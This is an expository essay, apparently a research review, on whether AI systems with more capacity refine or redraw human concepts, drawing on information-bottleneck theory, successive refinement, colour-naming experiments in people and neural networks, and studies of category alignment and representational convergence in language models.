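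Finzi and colleagues expect cases like rule 54 to be uncommon. They think more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might in principle replace all of that structure, but they think running it would take too much computation for any observer that could physically exist. But epiplexity measures only how much structure an observer finds, so a higher value could mean that a system has added detail to human concepts or that it has replaced them with more complicated ones.

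### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues begin by comparing the number of distinctions a network could make with the number of possible finite descriptions. All finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, can go in one numbered list, with shorter ones first. If a network's activity could vary continuously, it would have infinitely many possible states. By Cantor's theorem, there would be more ways to divide those states into two groups than places on the list, so some divisions would have no finite description.

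Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A list could therefore, in principle, describe any division of those states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that only experiments can establish whether trained networks use distinctions that people cannot describe.

Another reason the count is weak evidence about trained networks is that every distinction they make has a finite description. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, fit in a 350-gigabyte file. That file, together with a short instruction for reading off the relevant activity, specifies every distinction the network makes. Counting cannot settle whether these distinctions also have descriptions short enough for people to understand. The same count would apply to human brains, which also have a vast number of possible states, yet people share many concepts.

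Pierucci and colleagues define the space they want to explore as

X = M \ H,

where M contains all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H contains those that people can adequately interpret. They call the members of X xeno-representations. So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside networks. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and they suggest that researchers find familiar concepts because those are what they look for. Many methods start with a human concept, such as deception, and search the network for it. This is a real bias, but the findings would look the same if X were almost empty.

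They propose searching in the opposite direction. Researchers would first find a pattern of activity that recurs reliably, then check that altering it changes the network's behaviour, and only then try to say what it represents. The pattern would be a candidate for an alien concept if its effects were stable but every description of it was poor. This test would distinguish alien concepts from arbitrary divisions, which have no such effects. It would be harder to distinguish them from concepts that people could describe with more effort, because there may be a good description that nobody has found yet.

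Pierucci and colleagues have not identified any xeno-representations, and their examples are hypothetical. One example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that ends unexpectedly, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People might call it "overturned expectation", but the network could be using a more precise relation that has no name.

Pierucci and colleagues also describe how training might produce such concepts. When several AI agents train together on a shared task, they benefit from messages that are useful to one another, whether or not people can understand them. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents started out communicating in human language and drifted away from it when the reward depended only on success at another task. If communication is limited, the agents also have a reason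 to leave out every distinction their partners do not need. A *tight* limit therefore helps push the agents away from human concepts, and could do so even if they were no more capable than people.

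## Does extra capacity refine categories or redraw them?

A mind that gains memory can refine its old categories or redraw them. Engineers face a similar choice when they compress pictures or speech so that they can send a rough version first and add detail later. The best rough version is not always a good starting point for the best detailed one. Their theory of this problem shows when extra capacity leaves old boundaries in place.

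### The fewest bits for a given error

Rate-distortion theory calculates the fewest bits that can describe something to within a given average error. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;T) over all rules p(t|x) with E[d(X,T)] ≤ D.

Here X is the item and T is the category. The rule p(t|x) gives the probability of putting item x in category t, d(x,t) is the error from using t in place of x, and D is the largest acceptable average error. Categories are hard if each item always goes in the same one, and soft if the rule assigns some items partly by chance.

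Describing a fair coin toss exactly takes one bit. If 10% of the results may be wrong, R(D) falls to 0.53 bits per toss. A sender who encodes tosses one at a time needs at least 0.8 bits per toss, achieved by leaving out a fifth of them and letting the receiver guess. To approach 0.53, the sender has to encode long blocks of tosses together. The classical theorems allow long blocks and soft categories, whereas a person who calls something a bird usually makes one hard choice about one animal.

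Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that choosing an error measure arbitrarily means arbitrarily choosing which features matter. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript, and nobody knows the right way to score the loss of each acoustic detail. They therefore replace the error measure with a target, such as the words spoken or the speaker's identity.

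### How categories split

The information bottleneck method chooses categories that minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

As before, X is the item and T is the category, which can depend only on X. Y is the target, the thing worth predicting. I(X;T) is the number of bits the category keeps about the item, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about the target. β is the maximum number of extra bits about the item worth keeping to gain one more bit about the target. A mind that comes to need fewer resources to store each bit can use a higher β.

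Tishby and colleagues show that the best categories satisfy

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] measures how much worse the category predicts the target than the item itself does. Items therefore tend to go together if they support similar predictions. When β is zero, everything is in one category. As β grows, smaller differences in prediction become worth keeping.

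Suppose half the animals in a wood are birds and half are mammals, and the target is whether an animal flees from a camera. Birds flee 70% of the time and mammals 30%, so knowing the kind of animal removes only 0.12 of the one bit of uncertainty about the target. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) uses a mathematically identical case. The best solution has a single category until β reaches 6.25, and above that value it has two, which are barely distinct at first. The best rule still puts 10% of animals in the wrong category when β is about 8.3, and 1% when β is about 14.

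Agmon finds that a new category more often grows from nothing, beginning with a tiny share of the items, than arises by splitting. Occasionally, a different solution becomes the best one, and the categories change abruptly. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) describes a simple way to look for splits: make two slightly different copies of a category, recalculate, and see whether they drift apart. This procedure does not guarantee the best solution overall.

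Trained networks also show sudden changes. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes image-recognition models trained with different values of β on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Their accuracy rose in jumps as β changed. On images of handwritten digits, the theory predicted when models would begin to learn new classes.

The word "split" suggests that the new categories fit inside the old ones. They may not, even in a very simple case.

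### Six beetles

Suppose a collector finds beetles 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 centimetres long, all equally often. The collector records only each beetle's category and later estimates the beetle's length as the average for that category. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true length.

With two hard categories, the best choice is *short* {1, 2, 3} and *long* {4, 5, 6}. The estimates are 2 and 5 centimetres, and the average squared error is 2/3. With three categories, the best choice is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Every estimate is then off by half a centimetre, so the average squared error is 1/4. The new category *medium* {3, 4} straddles the old boundary between 3 and 4. If the collector keeps that boundary and divides only the long beetles, into {4} and {5, 6}, the average squared error is 5/12.

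Going from two categories to three therefore redraws them, because the collector cannot tell from the label *medium* whether a beetle was short or long in the old sense. With the old labels, the collector could always say whether a beetle was longer than 3.5 centimetres, but with the new ones would have to guess about the medium beetles and would be right only five times in six overall.

With six categories, each length has its own, and the collector can recover both older systems exactly. Four categories are enough if they are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Five other sets of four give equally accurate length estimates, but none of them preserves both systems. *Medium* is always understandable, because a person can explain it as the longest of the short beetles and the shortest of the long ones.

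The same steps appear if the number of categories is free but each bit in the label has a price, measured in units of error:

| Price of a bit | Best categories | Bits | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.25 | all six lengths together | 0 | 2.92 |
| 0.71 to 2.25 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 to 0.71 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.25 | one for each length | 2.58 | 0 |

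As the penalty falls smoothly, the number of categories in the best set jumps from two to three, then directly to six. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) describes the same kind of jump, always to a larger number of categories, in a version of the information bottleneck that penalizes longer labels.

No real system can give everything its own category, so perfect recovery at the end is specific to the small example. But the damage from redrawing can also shrink gradually as categories are added. Suppose beetle lengths are spread evenly over a range. The best k categories are then k equal intervals. If k is odd, the middle interval straddles the old boundary between short and long and contains 1/k of the beetles. The old label is uncertain for a third of the beetles with three categories, but for less than 1% with 101.

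The share falls more slowly if a mind spreads its capacity over several features. A mind that divides each of ten features into 11 intervals has about 26 billion categories, yet an old boundary through the middle of one feature still cuts through categories containing 9% of items. But a label for one of 26 billion categories takes only 35 bits.

### The cost of keeping old boundaries

The collector could avoid redrawing by planning ahead. Starting with {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} gives an error of 11/12 instead of 2/3, which is 1.375 times the best possible. But splitting the larger category then produces the best three categories, and later splits can also achieve the lowest possible error. A collector who starts with *short* and *long* and keeps that boundary has 5/3 times the best possible error with three categories.

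Computer scientists call the unavoidable part of this loss the price of hierarchy. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) defines it by comparing the best nested system, in which every new category fits inside an old one, with the best categories at each stage. For the six beetles, the price is 1.375.

*The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) reports that there is always a nested system whose squared error is at most 32 times the best possible at every stage. For plain distance from the centre of the category, the factor is 16. If the error is the diameter or radius of the largest category, no nested system can guarantee a factor below 2. For plain distance, *The Art of Being Difficult* uses a combined human and AI search to construct cases in which every nested system does worse than the best categories at some stage.

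These results are mildly reassuring about human concepts. The penalty for nesting has an upper limit that does not rise with the number of categories, though a factor of 32 would be a strong incentive to redraw them. However, the guarantees apply to nested systems designed with every later stage in mind, and human concepts developed without any knowledge of what a system with a million times the memory would need.

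### When the coarse description adds nothing

Let T₁ be the best coarse description and T₂ the best fine one. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, proved that a sender can start with T₁ and reach T₂ without wasting any bits exactly when the two can satisfy

I(X;T₁|T₂) = 0.

Successive refinement requires that the coarse description add nothing about the source once the fine one is known. The beetle example does not meet this condition. When T₂ is *medium*, which happens a third of the time, learning from T₁ whether the beetle was short or long provides one more bit, so I(X;T₁|T₂) is 1/3 of a bit.

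Equitz and Cover describe a similar failure for a normally distributed quantity, such as people's heights. With one bit, the best hard categories are above and below average. With two bits, the best four categories subdivide those two, but with three bits, the best eight do not subdivide the four, because the boundaries 0.98 standard deviations above and below the average move out to 1.05. Only about 3% of people are between the old and new positions, so the categories are redrawn only slightly.

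Long blocks remove this failure completely. For a normal distribution with variance σ² and squared error,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D).

Suppose that a sender first describes the data to within an error D₁, then describes what is left over to within a smaller error D₂. The total number of bits is

½ log₂(σ²/D₁) + ½ log₂(D₁/D₂) = ½ log₂(σ²/D₂),

which is exactly what it would take to describe the data to within D₂ in one step. Long blocks are also more efficient. One bit per item gives an error of 0.36σ² when the sender handles items singly, but the error can approach 0.25σ² in long blocks.

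Equitz and Cover also proved that refinement works for any finite set of items if every mistake counts equally. When some mistakes count more than others, it can fail even with long blocks. In their counterexample, each item has one of three ordered values, and the error is the number of steps between the true value and the estimate. For example, if 45% of animals are small, 10% are medium and 45% are large, *medium* is a useful answer when almost no bits are available, because it is never more than one step wrong. Between about 0.04 and 0.79 bits per animal, the best description uses only *small* and *large*, and above 0.79 bits it uses *medium* again.

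The coarse description sometimes makes a medium animal more likely, but the fine one never does, because the probability of a medium animal is 10% whether the label is *small* or *large*. So no one could work out the coarse description from the fine one. The waste is tiny, though, because at worst the sender starts again and loses the coarse description, which contains less than 0.04 bits.

*Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) notes that describing something in stages is in general less efficient than describing it separately for each purpose. *All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) shows that, for squared error and long blocks of independent items, a sender can refine in stages using at most half a bit per item more than necessary at each stage. Half a bit would be a large share of the 1.58 bits that three beetle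 categories take, but only 2.5% of a 20-bit description.

### How badly refinement fails

These results use a fixed error measure. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, ask the same question about categories chosen to predict a target. Their example is a school course in which advanced students have to unlearn some of what they were taught as beginners, even though those lessons were the best possible introduction for students who went no further.

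Charvin and colleagues prove that refinement always works in three cases. In the first, the source and target follow a joint normal distribution. In the second, the source completely determines the target, although the solution used in the proof is just a noisy copy of the target that becomes less noisy as capacity grows. In the third, the source and target have two possible values each, as in the example of birds, mammals and fleeing, and the proof covers one step from a coarse description to a finer one.

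In other cases, they measure the failure by

U = the minimum of I(X;T₁|T₂),

which they call unique information. It is what the coarse description reveals about the source and the fine one does not. The minimum is there because the theory determines how each description relates to the source but not how the two relate to each other, so Charvin and colleagues assume the most favourable relationship. Hard categories leave no such freedom. For the beetles, U is 1/3 of a bit, or about 17% of the 1.92 bits that the two descriptions contain together.

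Charvin and colleagues generated random probability tables for the source and target, with up to 20 possible items and ten possible outcomes. Exact refinement often failed, but not by much. In each problem, they looked for the pair of descriptions with the largest loss relative to the information the two contained together. That loss was typically about 1%, never exceeded 5.4%, and did not seem to grow with the size of the problem.

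With three items, each category can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the items. A point near one corner means that the category almost always contains that item. Two categories form the ends of a line, and refinement requires the line for the fine description to contain the line for the coarse one. As capacity rises, the two ends usually follow slightly curved paths, so the new line does not quite contain the old one. When a third category appears, the three points form a triangle, which can contain the older lines. Losses therefore often fell sharply when a new category appeared, but with the beetles, a new category caused the failure.

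Charvin and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that refinement is exact if and only if the fine description is at least as useful as the coarse one for every task, including tasks nobody had in mind when choosing the categories. When refinement is not exact, a description with more bits can do worse on a task that suited the old one, as in the question about beetles longer than 3.5 centimetres.

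The small losses are encouraging, but random tables are unlike the world people live in. Charvin and colleagues say it is far from clear whether their findings extend to more complex situations. A 1% loss could also matter a great deal if it came from losing a rare but important distinction, such as that between safe and poisonous mushrooms.

### One set of features for every budget

*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) shows that when the variables are jointly normal, the best features stay the same at every β, and only the precision given to each one changes. A feature whose correlation with its part of the target is ρ becomes worth recording when β exceeds 1/ρ². Features with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 therefore come into use at β = 1.23, 4 and 6.25. In this case, a mind with more capacity adds new features and records the old ones more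 precisely, but never replaces them.

Tavakoli and Bose also show that, for any distribution, one fixed set of features can serve every budget without loss if it preserves everything the source reveals about the target. They tested a practical version of this on four image datasets. They trained a network once without an information limit, froze it, and added a small compressor for each of eight budgets. Accuracy averaged 65.6% over the budgets, compared with 57.3% for networks trained separately for each budget. The advantage came mainly from the tightest budgets, where the separately trained networks did very badly.

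Systems with tight and loose limits can thus use the same underlying features. But the tightly limited systems in this experiment got their features from a network without such a limit. Human concepts are a harder case because they formed under tight limits and may not preserve everything a stronger system needs.

### Bits, computing steps and targets

All these formulas count bits but not the computation needed to find the categories or decide where an item belongs. That computation can make the best long-block codes impractical. Encoding 20 items together at two bits each takes 2⁴⁰ comparisons, or about a trillion, if the sender checks every possible description. Equitz and Cover point out that for a normal distribution, the sender can instead encode the items in two stages of one bit per item, which takes only about two million comparisons.

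Limited computation is therefore a reason to keep categories nested, even where nesting makes them somewhat less accurate. A system with much more computing power could search for better categories that cut across the old ones. This might help with something like the beetles, but not with a normal distribution, where the nested description is already as good as any. More memory and more computation can thus affect concepts differently, and a theory based only on the number of bits cannot distinguish the two.

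The bottleneck method also assumes that the mind already knows how items and targets are related. It therefore leaves out cases like the bats and squirrels, where a better model of the world redraws the categories.

The most important restriction is that the target stays fixed. The pixel game and the compressors with different targets showed that a new target can require unrelated categories even if capacity does not change. Charvin and colleagues mention changing targets as a subject for future work. This restriction matters for predictions about AI because people tend to give more capable systems new tasks.

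## What experiments on colour names and everyday categories show

People can tell apart far more colours than they have everyday words for, so every colour word is a compressed description. Languages divide up the colours differently, so researchers can compare many human solutions to the same compression problem. If a limit on bits shapes human concepts, each language's colour words should describe colours nearly as accurately as possible for the number of bits they use.

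### Colour names in 111 languages

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, using data from American English and the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips.

In the model, each language is a code between a speaker and a listener. The speaker has a rough idea of a colour, which the model represents as a small cloud of similar colours. The speaker says one word, and the listener tries to reconstruct the cloud. The language's complexity is the number of bits the word carries about what the speaker had in mind, and its accuracy is the number of bits the word carries about the colour itself. The bottleneck method trades complexity off against accuracy at a rate set by β. The model uses distances in CIELAB,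 a three-dimensional colour space, to approximate how different colours look to people.

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which it came closest to the best possible score, then measured the remaining gap. The gap averaged 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 bits under a rival theory in which complexity is the number of common colour words. The researchers also compared each language's categories with the optimal ones, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average difference was 0.18 for the bottleneck and 0.47 for the rival theory. They calculated all these averages on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers have each colour in mind.

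The optimal systems have only one adjustable parameter for each language, β. When β is 1 or less, the best system uses one word for all the colours. In a longer paper, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) report that small changes in β largely account for the variation between languages.

This is good evidence that colour words compress efficiently, but it does not show which limit is responsible. The researchers estimated β from each language's colour words, without measuring its speakers' memory or computation. Speakers of all 111 languages presumably have much the same memory, so memory is unlikely to explain why their languages differ. Some communities may need to distinguish colours more finely than others.

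### Where the boundaries fall

Any tidy division of the colours might have scored well. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) examined this possibility in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, using convexity as the measure of tidiness. A category is convex if everything between any two of its members is also a member, so a convex colour category has no gaps or stray patches. Most human colour categories are close to convex.

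Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 colour systems with between 3 and 17 perfectly convex categories. Many were highly inefficient, which shows that convexity does not guarantee efficiency. The results don't show how common such systems are, because the search deliberately targeted inaccurate ones. Efficient categories don't have to be convex either. Someone giving directions might need only the categories *straight* (forwards or backwards) and *turn* (left or right). Neither is convex, because each groups opposite directions and leaves out the ones in between.

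Another test shifted all of a language's category boundaries by the same amount around the range of hues, keeping the categories' shapes. The shifted systems were still highly convex. Efficiency distinguished the real systems from such variants much better than convexity did, and using both measures hardly improved the prediction over efficiency alone.

The shifted systems have as many categories as the real ones, so a limit on the number of categories would allow both. If human colour perception were even around the hues, and people needed to talk about every hue equally often, shifting the boundaries would not change efficiency. The limit affects how coarse the categories are, but their positions depend on how people perceive colour and which colours they need to talk about.

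### Containers and animals

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the method beyond colour. Dutch and French speakers' names for 192 containers were 0.16 to 0.18 bits from the optimum, compared with 0.29 to 0.31 for systems with the same names shuffled among the containers. Both languages fitted best at a β of about 1.2.

The researchers also applied the bottleneck to 113 classes of animal described by 757 features. As β increased, the categories formed a hierarchy that broadly matched how animal vocabularies grow across languages, with some mismatches. This is weaker evidence than the colour results because the researchers compared one computed hierarchy with general tendencies instead of scoring the words of many languages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists further cases in which human languages are close to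 the optimum, including personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense.

None of these studies relaxed a computational limit to see whether the categories changed. That test is hard to run on people, but researchers can run it on neural networks.

### Networks that invent their own colour words

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), pairs of networks played a game with the same 330 colours. One network, the Speaker, received a target colour and sent one word to the other, the Listener, which had to pick the target from two colours. The words had no meaning at first. The networks learned only from whether the Listener chose correctly, so nothing in the training rewarded simple or efficient vocabularies.

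The Speaker had 1,024 words available, more than enough to give each colour its own name. Naming every colour separately would take about 8.4 bits, but the networks developed systems that carried only 0.84 to 2.8 bits about the colour. These systems were as close to the optimum as human languages are, and they fell within the same narrow range of complexity as human languages, which corresponds to values of β between 1 and 1.14.

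The researchers varied how finely the networks had to distinguish colours by excluding the most similar pairs from the game. They also built artificial naming systems by grouping nearby colours, and found the simplest of these that always won:

| Most similar pairs excluded | Networks' best success rate | Bits the networks used | Bits in the simplest perfect system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.5% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
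| 50% | 98.8% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 98.8% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

Harder games tended to produce more complex vocabularies, as the explanation based on communities' needs predicts. But the networks' vocabularies were simpler than a perfect score required. In the hardest game, the networks used fewer than half the bits of the simplest perfect system and made a few mistakes.

Some of the resemblance to human languages remains unexplained. Languages with only two colour words are extremely rare, and the survey contains none. The networks also used at least three words, even when the researchers changed the game so that two would have been enough to win every time.

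### When messages become less discrete

Words are discrete, so a speaker can say "blue" or "green" but cannot send a signal that is 70% one and 30% the other. Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that this restriction kept the vocabularies simple, so they loosened it during training.

In the strictest version, the Speaker always sent exactly one word. In the looser versions, it could send a blend of words during training, and a setting controlled how evenly it could mix them. All the networks had to use single words in tests after training. The more blending the training allowed, the more complex the final vocabularies became. With the loosest setting, the vocabularies were also clearly inefficient, meaning that their extra bits added less accuracy than they could have.

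This is the most direct evidence in the colour studies that a limit shapes categories, because when the researchers changed the limit, the categories changed too. The networks had no bodies, so an efficient vocabulary does not require the effort of speaking or anything else specific to human bodies. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient categories may be a general property of systems that communicate in discrete signals.

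The restriction seems to come from how hard it is for two networks to agree on the meanings of separate words when they learn only from success or failure. The networks were not short of bits in Shannon's sense, since a choice among 1,024 words can carry ten bits and they used fewer than three. Training with single words was so difficult that many runs failed, and the researchers analysed only the successful ones.

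Chaabouni and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. A larger Listener made no significant difference. A larger Speaker produced a simpler vocabulary, but only when messages were discrete. They suggest that the larger Speaker used its extra computing power to find a code that needed fewer bits. Loosening the limit on computation therefore did not produce finer colour categories, and it produced coarser ones as long as communication remained difficult.

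The experiment still depends on human biology, because the networks received the colours as CIELAB coordinates, which are based on a model of human colour vision. The game also used CIELAB distances to determine which pairs were too similar. Networks that received the raw wavelengths of light, or the chips as a bee sees them, might have developed equally efficient vocabularies with quite different boundaries.

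Efficiency alone is also compatible with many possible systems. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* used networks too, and its abstract reports that communication alone gave different results from communication combined with teaching. With teaching, new learners repeatedly learned the vocabulary from earlier ones, and the resulting systems were both efficient and similar to human ones. Discrete messages may therefore explain why colour words are efficient without fully explaining why people have the particular ones they have.

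### Colour words in language models

Language models start with human colour words, so experiments on them test how closely their use of those words matches people's. Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 language models from six families to name the 330 colour chips in English. The models received each colour as three numbers giving its amounts of red, green and blue, and those that could process images also received it as a coloured square.

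Gemini 2.0 and a version of Google's smaller Gemma 3 named colours much as English speakers do. Many other models did not, despite training on enormous amounts of English text, and their naming systems were often simpler than that of English. Larger models that were also trained to follow instructions usually did better, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was an exception. Two models produced categories that resembled those of some little-documented languages in the World Color Survey more than those of English. They are unlikely to have copied these categories directly from text.

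Imel and Zaslavsky's experiments with made-up colour words show how a limit on learning can affect the categories a language model forms. With between 2 and 14 words, the categories became close to optimal after about four rounds, and Gemini's became more efficient than those people had produced in a similar experiment. With 14 words, each model had to learn from 84 examples in its prompt, and most models other than Gemini immediately began using only a few broad categories. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that these models were less able than Gemini to learn from so many examples at once.

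In this experiment, more capable language models therefore produced more complex categories, whereas a larger Speaker in the colour game produced simpler ones. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. The Speaker benefited from a code that was easier to transmit, while a language model had to distinguish many new words after seeing a few examples of each.

The models' results also depended heavily on how the researchers described the colours. All the models had difficulty matching English colour names when given CIELAB coordinates, although these describe the same colours and fit human perception better. In a further test, Gemini had to sort 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It had difficulty when given the circles as pairs of numbers, but formed increasingly compact categories when given images. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that colour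 codes are common online, while numbers for such circles are not. The models' efficient colour categories may therefore depend considerably on text about colour in their training data. The circle test gives some evidence of a more general tendency, but it used only one model and did not measure efficiency.

### Twenty-one shared colour terms

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colours to several models that process both images and text, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked them to name each colour 100 times in their own words. All the models used a common set of 21 English terms, which made up 67.7% of their replies. Classic research on human languages identified eleven basic colour terms.

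The models differed widely in how often they used the common terms. Two models used them in more than 88% of replies, while two others used other names in about half of theirs. These other names were mostly formed by adding words such as "light" and "dark", rather than being separate names such as "crimson". This usually refines the categories, since *light blue* is still a kind of *blue*.

The models agreed with people most often on the most typical colours. On 111 chips that people name consistently, the models matched the human names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 chips, they agreed with two computer models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time.

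Gomez-Villa and colleagues' results in other languages cast doubt on their suggestion that the 21 terms reflect perceptual categories that emerge naturally from training on images and text. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. They had the same memory, computing power and visual processing in every language, so neither these limits nor the colours can explain the drop. The researchers attribute it mainly to differences in training data. The number of shared terms also depends on which models are compared, because one model with a poor French vocabulary reduces the number of French terms that all of them share.

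The main experiment measured the behaviour of models of similar size and did not vary a computational limit. A smaller experiment compared models with 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had the same visual component. The models' choice of colour words changed with the size of the language component, so how a model names colours depends on more than visual processing.

### Furniture, fruit and birds

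Shani and colleagues studied everyday categories such as *furniture*, *fruit* and *bird*. They combined data from three psychological studies from the 1970s into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. They then examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, in more than 40 language models.

The researchers identified each model's categories using k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups and tries to keep each point as close as possible to the centre of its group. They asked for as many groups as there were human categories and compared the two sets on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at the layer, or stage of processing, where each model matched the human categories most closely.

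Every model recovered human categories to some extent, but how closely is uncertain. The paper gives an average score of about 0.45 for embeddings of single words without context. Yet in its detailed results for such embeddings, the highest score on any of the three datasets is 0.29, and most are below 0.1. The test also set the number of groups to match the human categories, so it could not show whether a model would naturally use finer ones.

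The match was worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings. Some older and much smaller systems did better. Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that learns from which words occur near one another, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The test used only distances between embeddings, so a model could score poorly and still answer correctly if asked which birds are typical.

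### Do models really compress more tightly than people?

Shani and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that language models compress more aggressively than people and lose fine distinctions as a result. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* repeats it in its review of the field. The conclusion rests on a score in which lower is better:

L = I(X;C) + average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category.

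Here X is the item and C is its category. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters the researchers tried.

The comparison is unfair to people, because k-means chooses its groups precisely to make the second term small. The human categories came from psychologists' lists, and nobody adjusted them to fit any set of embeddings. Suppose that a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the owl at 4 and the squirrel at 5. With two groups, k-means puts the robin with the bat and the owl with the squirrel. Both this grouping and the division into birds and mammals take one bit:

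| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, owl and squirrel | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Birds, mammals | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The human categories look four times as bad. But if a person judging similarity would place the robin at 0, the owl at 1, the bat at 4 and the squirrel at 5, the scores swap, and the model's grouping looks wasteful. The result therefore depends on whose distances the researchers use. The psychological studies did not provide embeddings, and Shani and colleagues do not say which ones they used to score the human categories.

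The score also adds bits to squared distances, which have no natural unit. Multiplying the embeddings by ten would leave the relationships between items unchanged but make the squared-distance term a hundred times larger. A better test would arrange the items according to people's similarity ratings and score both sets of categories in both arrangements. Until someone does this, the claim that people compress less tightly is unproven. The typicality results are better evidence of a difference, since they do not rely on k-means.

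Compression also means something different in the colour studies, where human languages came close to an optimum that researchers calculated from a model of human vision. Shani and colleagues had no such optimum to compare against, so they used closeness in embedding space instead. People can therefore be nearly optimal in the colour studies and look inefficient in Shani and colleagues' study without contradiction.

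### More parameters and more text

Shani and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters. In English, agreement with human categories did not consistently rise or fall with size. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. If looser limits drew models away from human categories, agreement should have fallen over this range.

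When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did agree better with the human categories. The researchers suggest that only the larger models had seen enough text in these languages, which would make the amount of training data the important limit.

The researchers tracked the effect of data more directly by examining 57 saved versions of a single model, OLMo-7B, from different points in its training. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then kept rising slowly over roughly two trillion more tokens. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the model came closer to human categories as its limit on data loosened. However, all the additional data was human text, which could have taught it those categories.

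## Do larger models become more like one another?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as neural networks grow, learn from more data and take on more tasks, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the world. They expect this even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. If systems shared concepts only because their limits were tight, larger models should instead be less alike than smaller ones, because they have more room to differ. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The pictures or sentences a network learns from are like those shadows.

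Agreement between two large models is compatible with some versions of the argument from limits. Two large models may have limits as similar as those of two small ones, so someone who thinks similar limits produce similar concepts could expect both pairs to agree. But if larger models agree more than smaller ones, agreement does not require tight limits.

### Two measures of agreement

Researchers have several measures of representational similarity, and most of the dispute is about two of them. Suppose that three networks each represent an animal by a single number:

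| Animal | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Owl | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bat | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Squirrel | 6 | 7 | 6 |

One measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, researchers find the k closest items in each network and calculate the share that the networks have in common, then average these shares across all items. With k = 1, networks A and B have an overlap of 1, because in both, the robin and the owl are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the bat and the squirrel. Networks A and C have an overlap of 0.75, because C places the owl closer to the bat than to the robin.

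The other main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. The first step is to subtract each network's average, which turns A's numbers into −3, −2, 2 and 3 and B's into −2, −5, 5 and 2. Multiplying the numbers for two animals then gives their similarity. For the robin and the owl it is 6 in A and 10 in B, and for the robin and the squirrel it is −9 in A and −4 in B. The score is

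CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the two networks' similarities for animals i and j, and the sums cover every combination, including each animal with itself. For A and B the score is 1024/1508, or 0.68. For A and C it is 0.89. Real networks have many numbers for each item, so the similarity of two items is a sum of such products.

Whether network B or C is more like A therefore depends on the measure. Neighbour overlap ignores exact distances, while CKA takes all of them into account. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They argue that the exact distances between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

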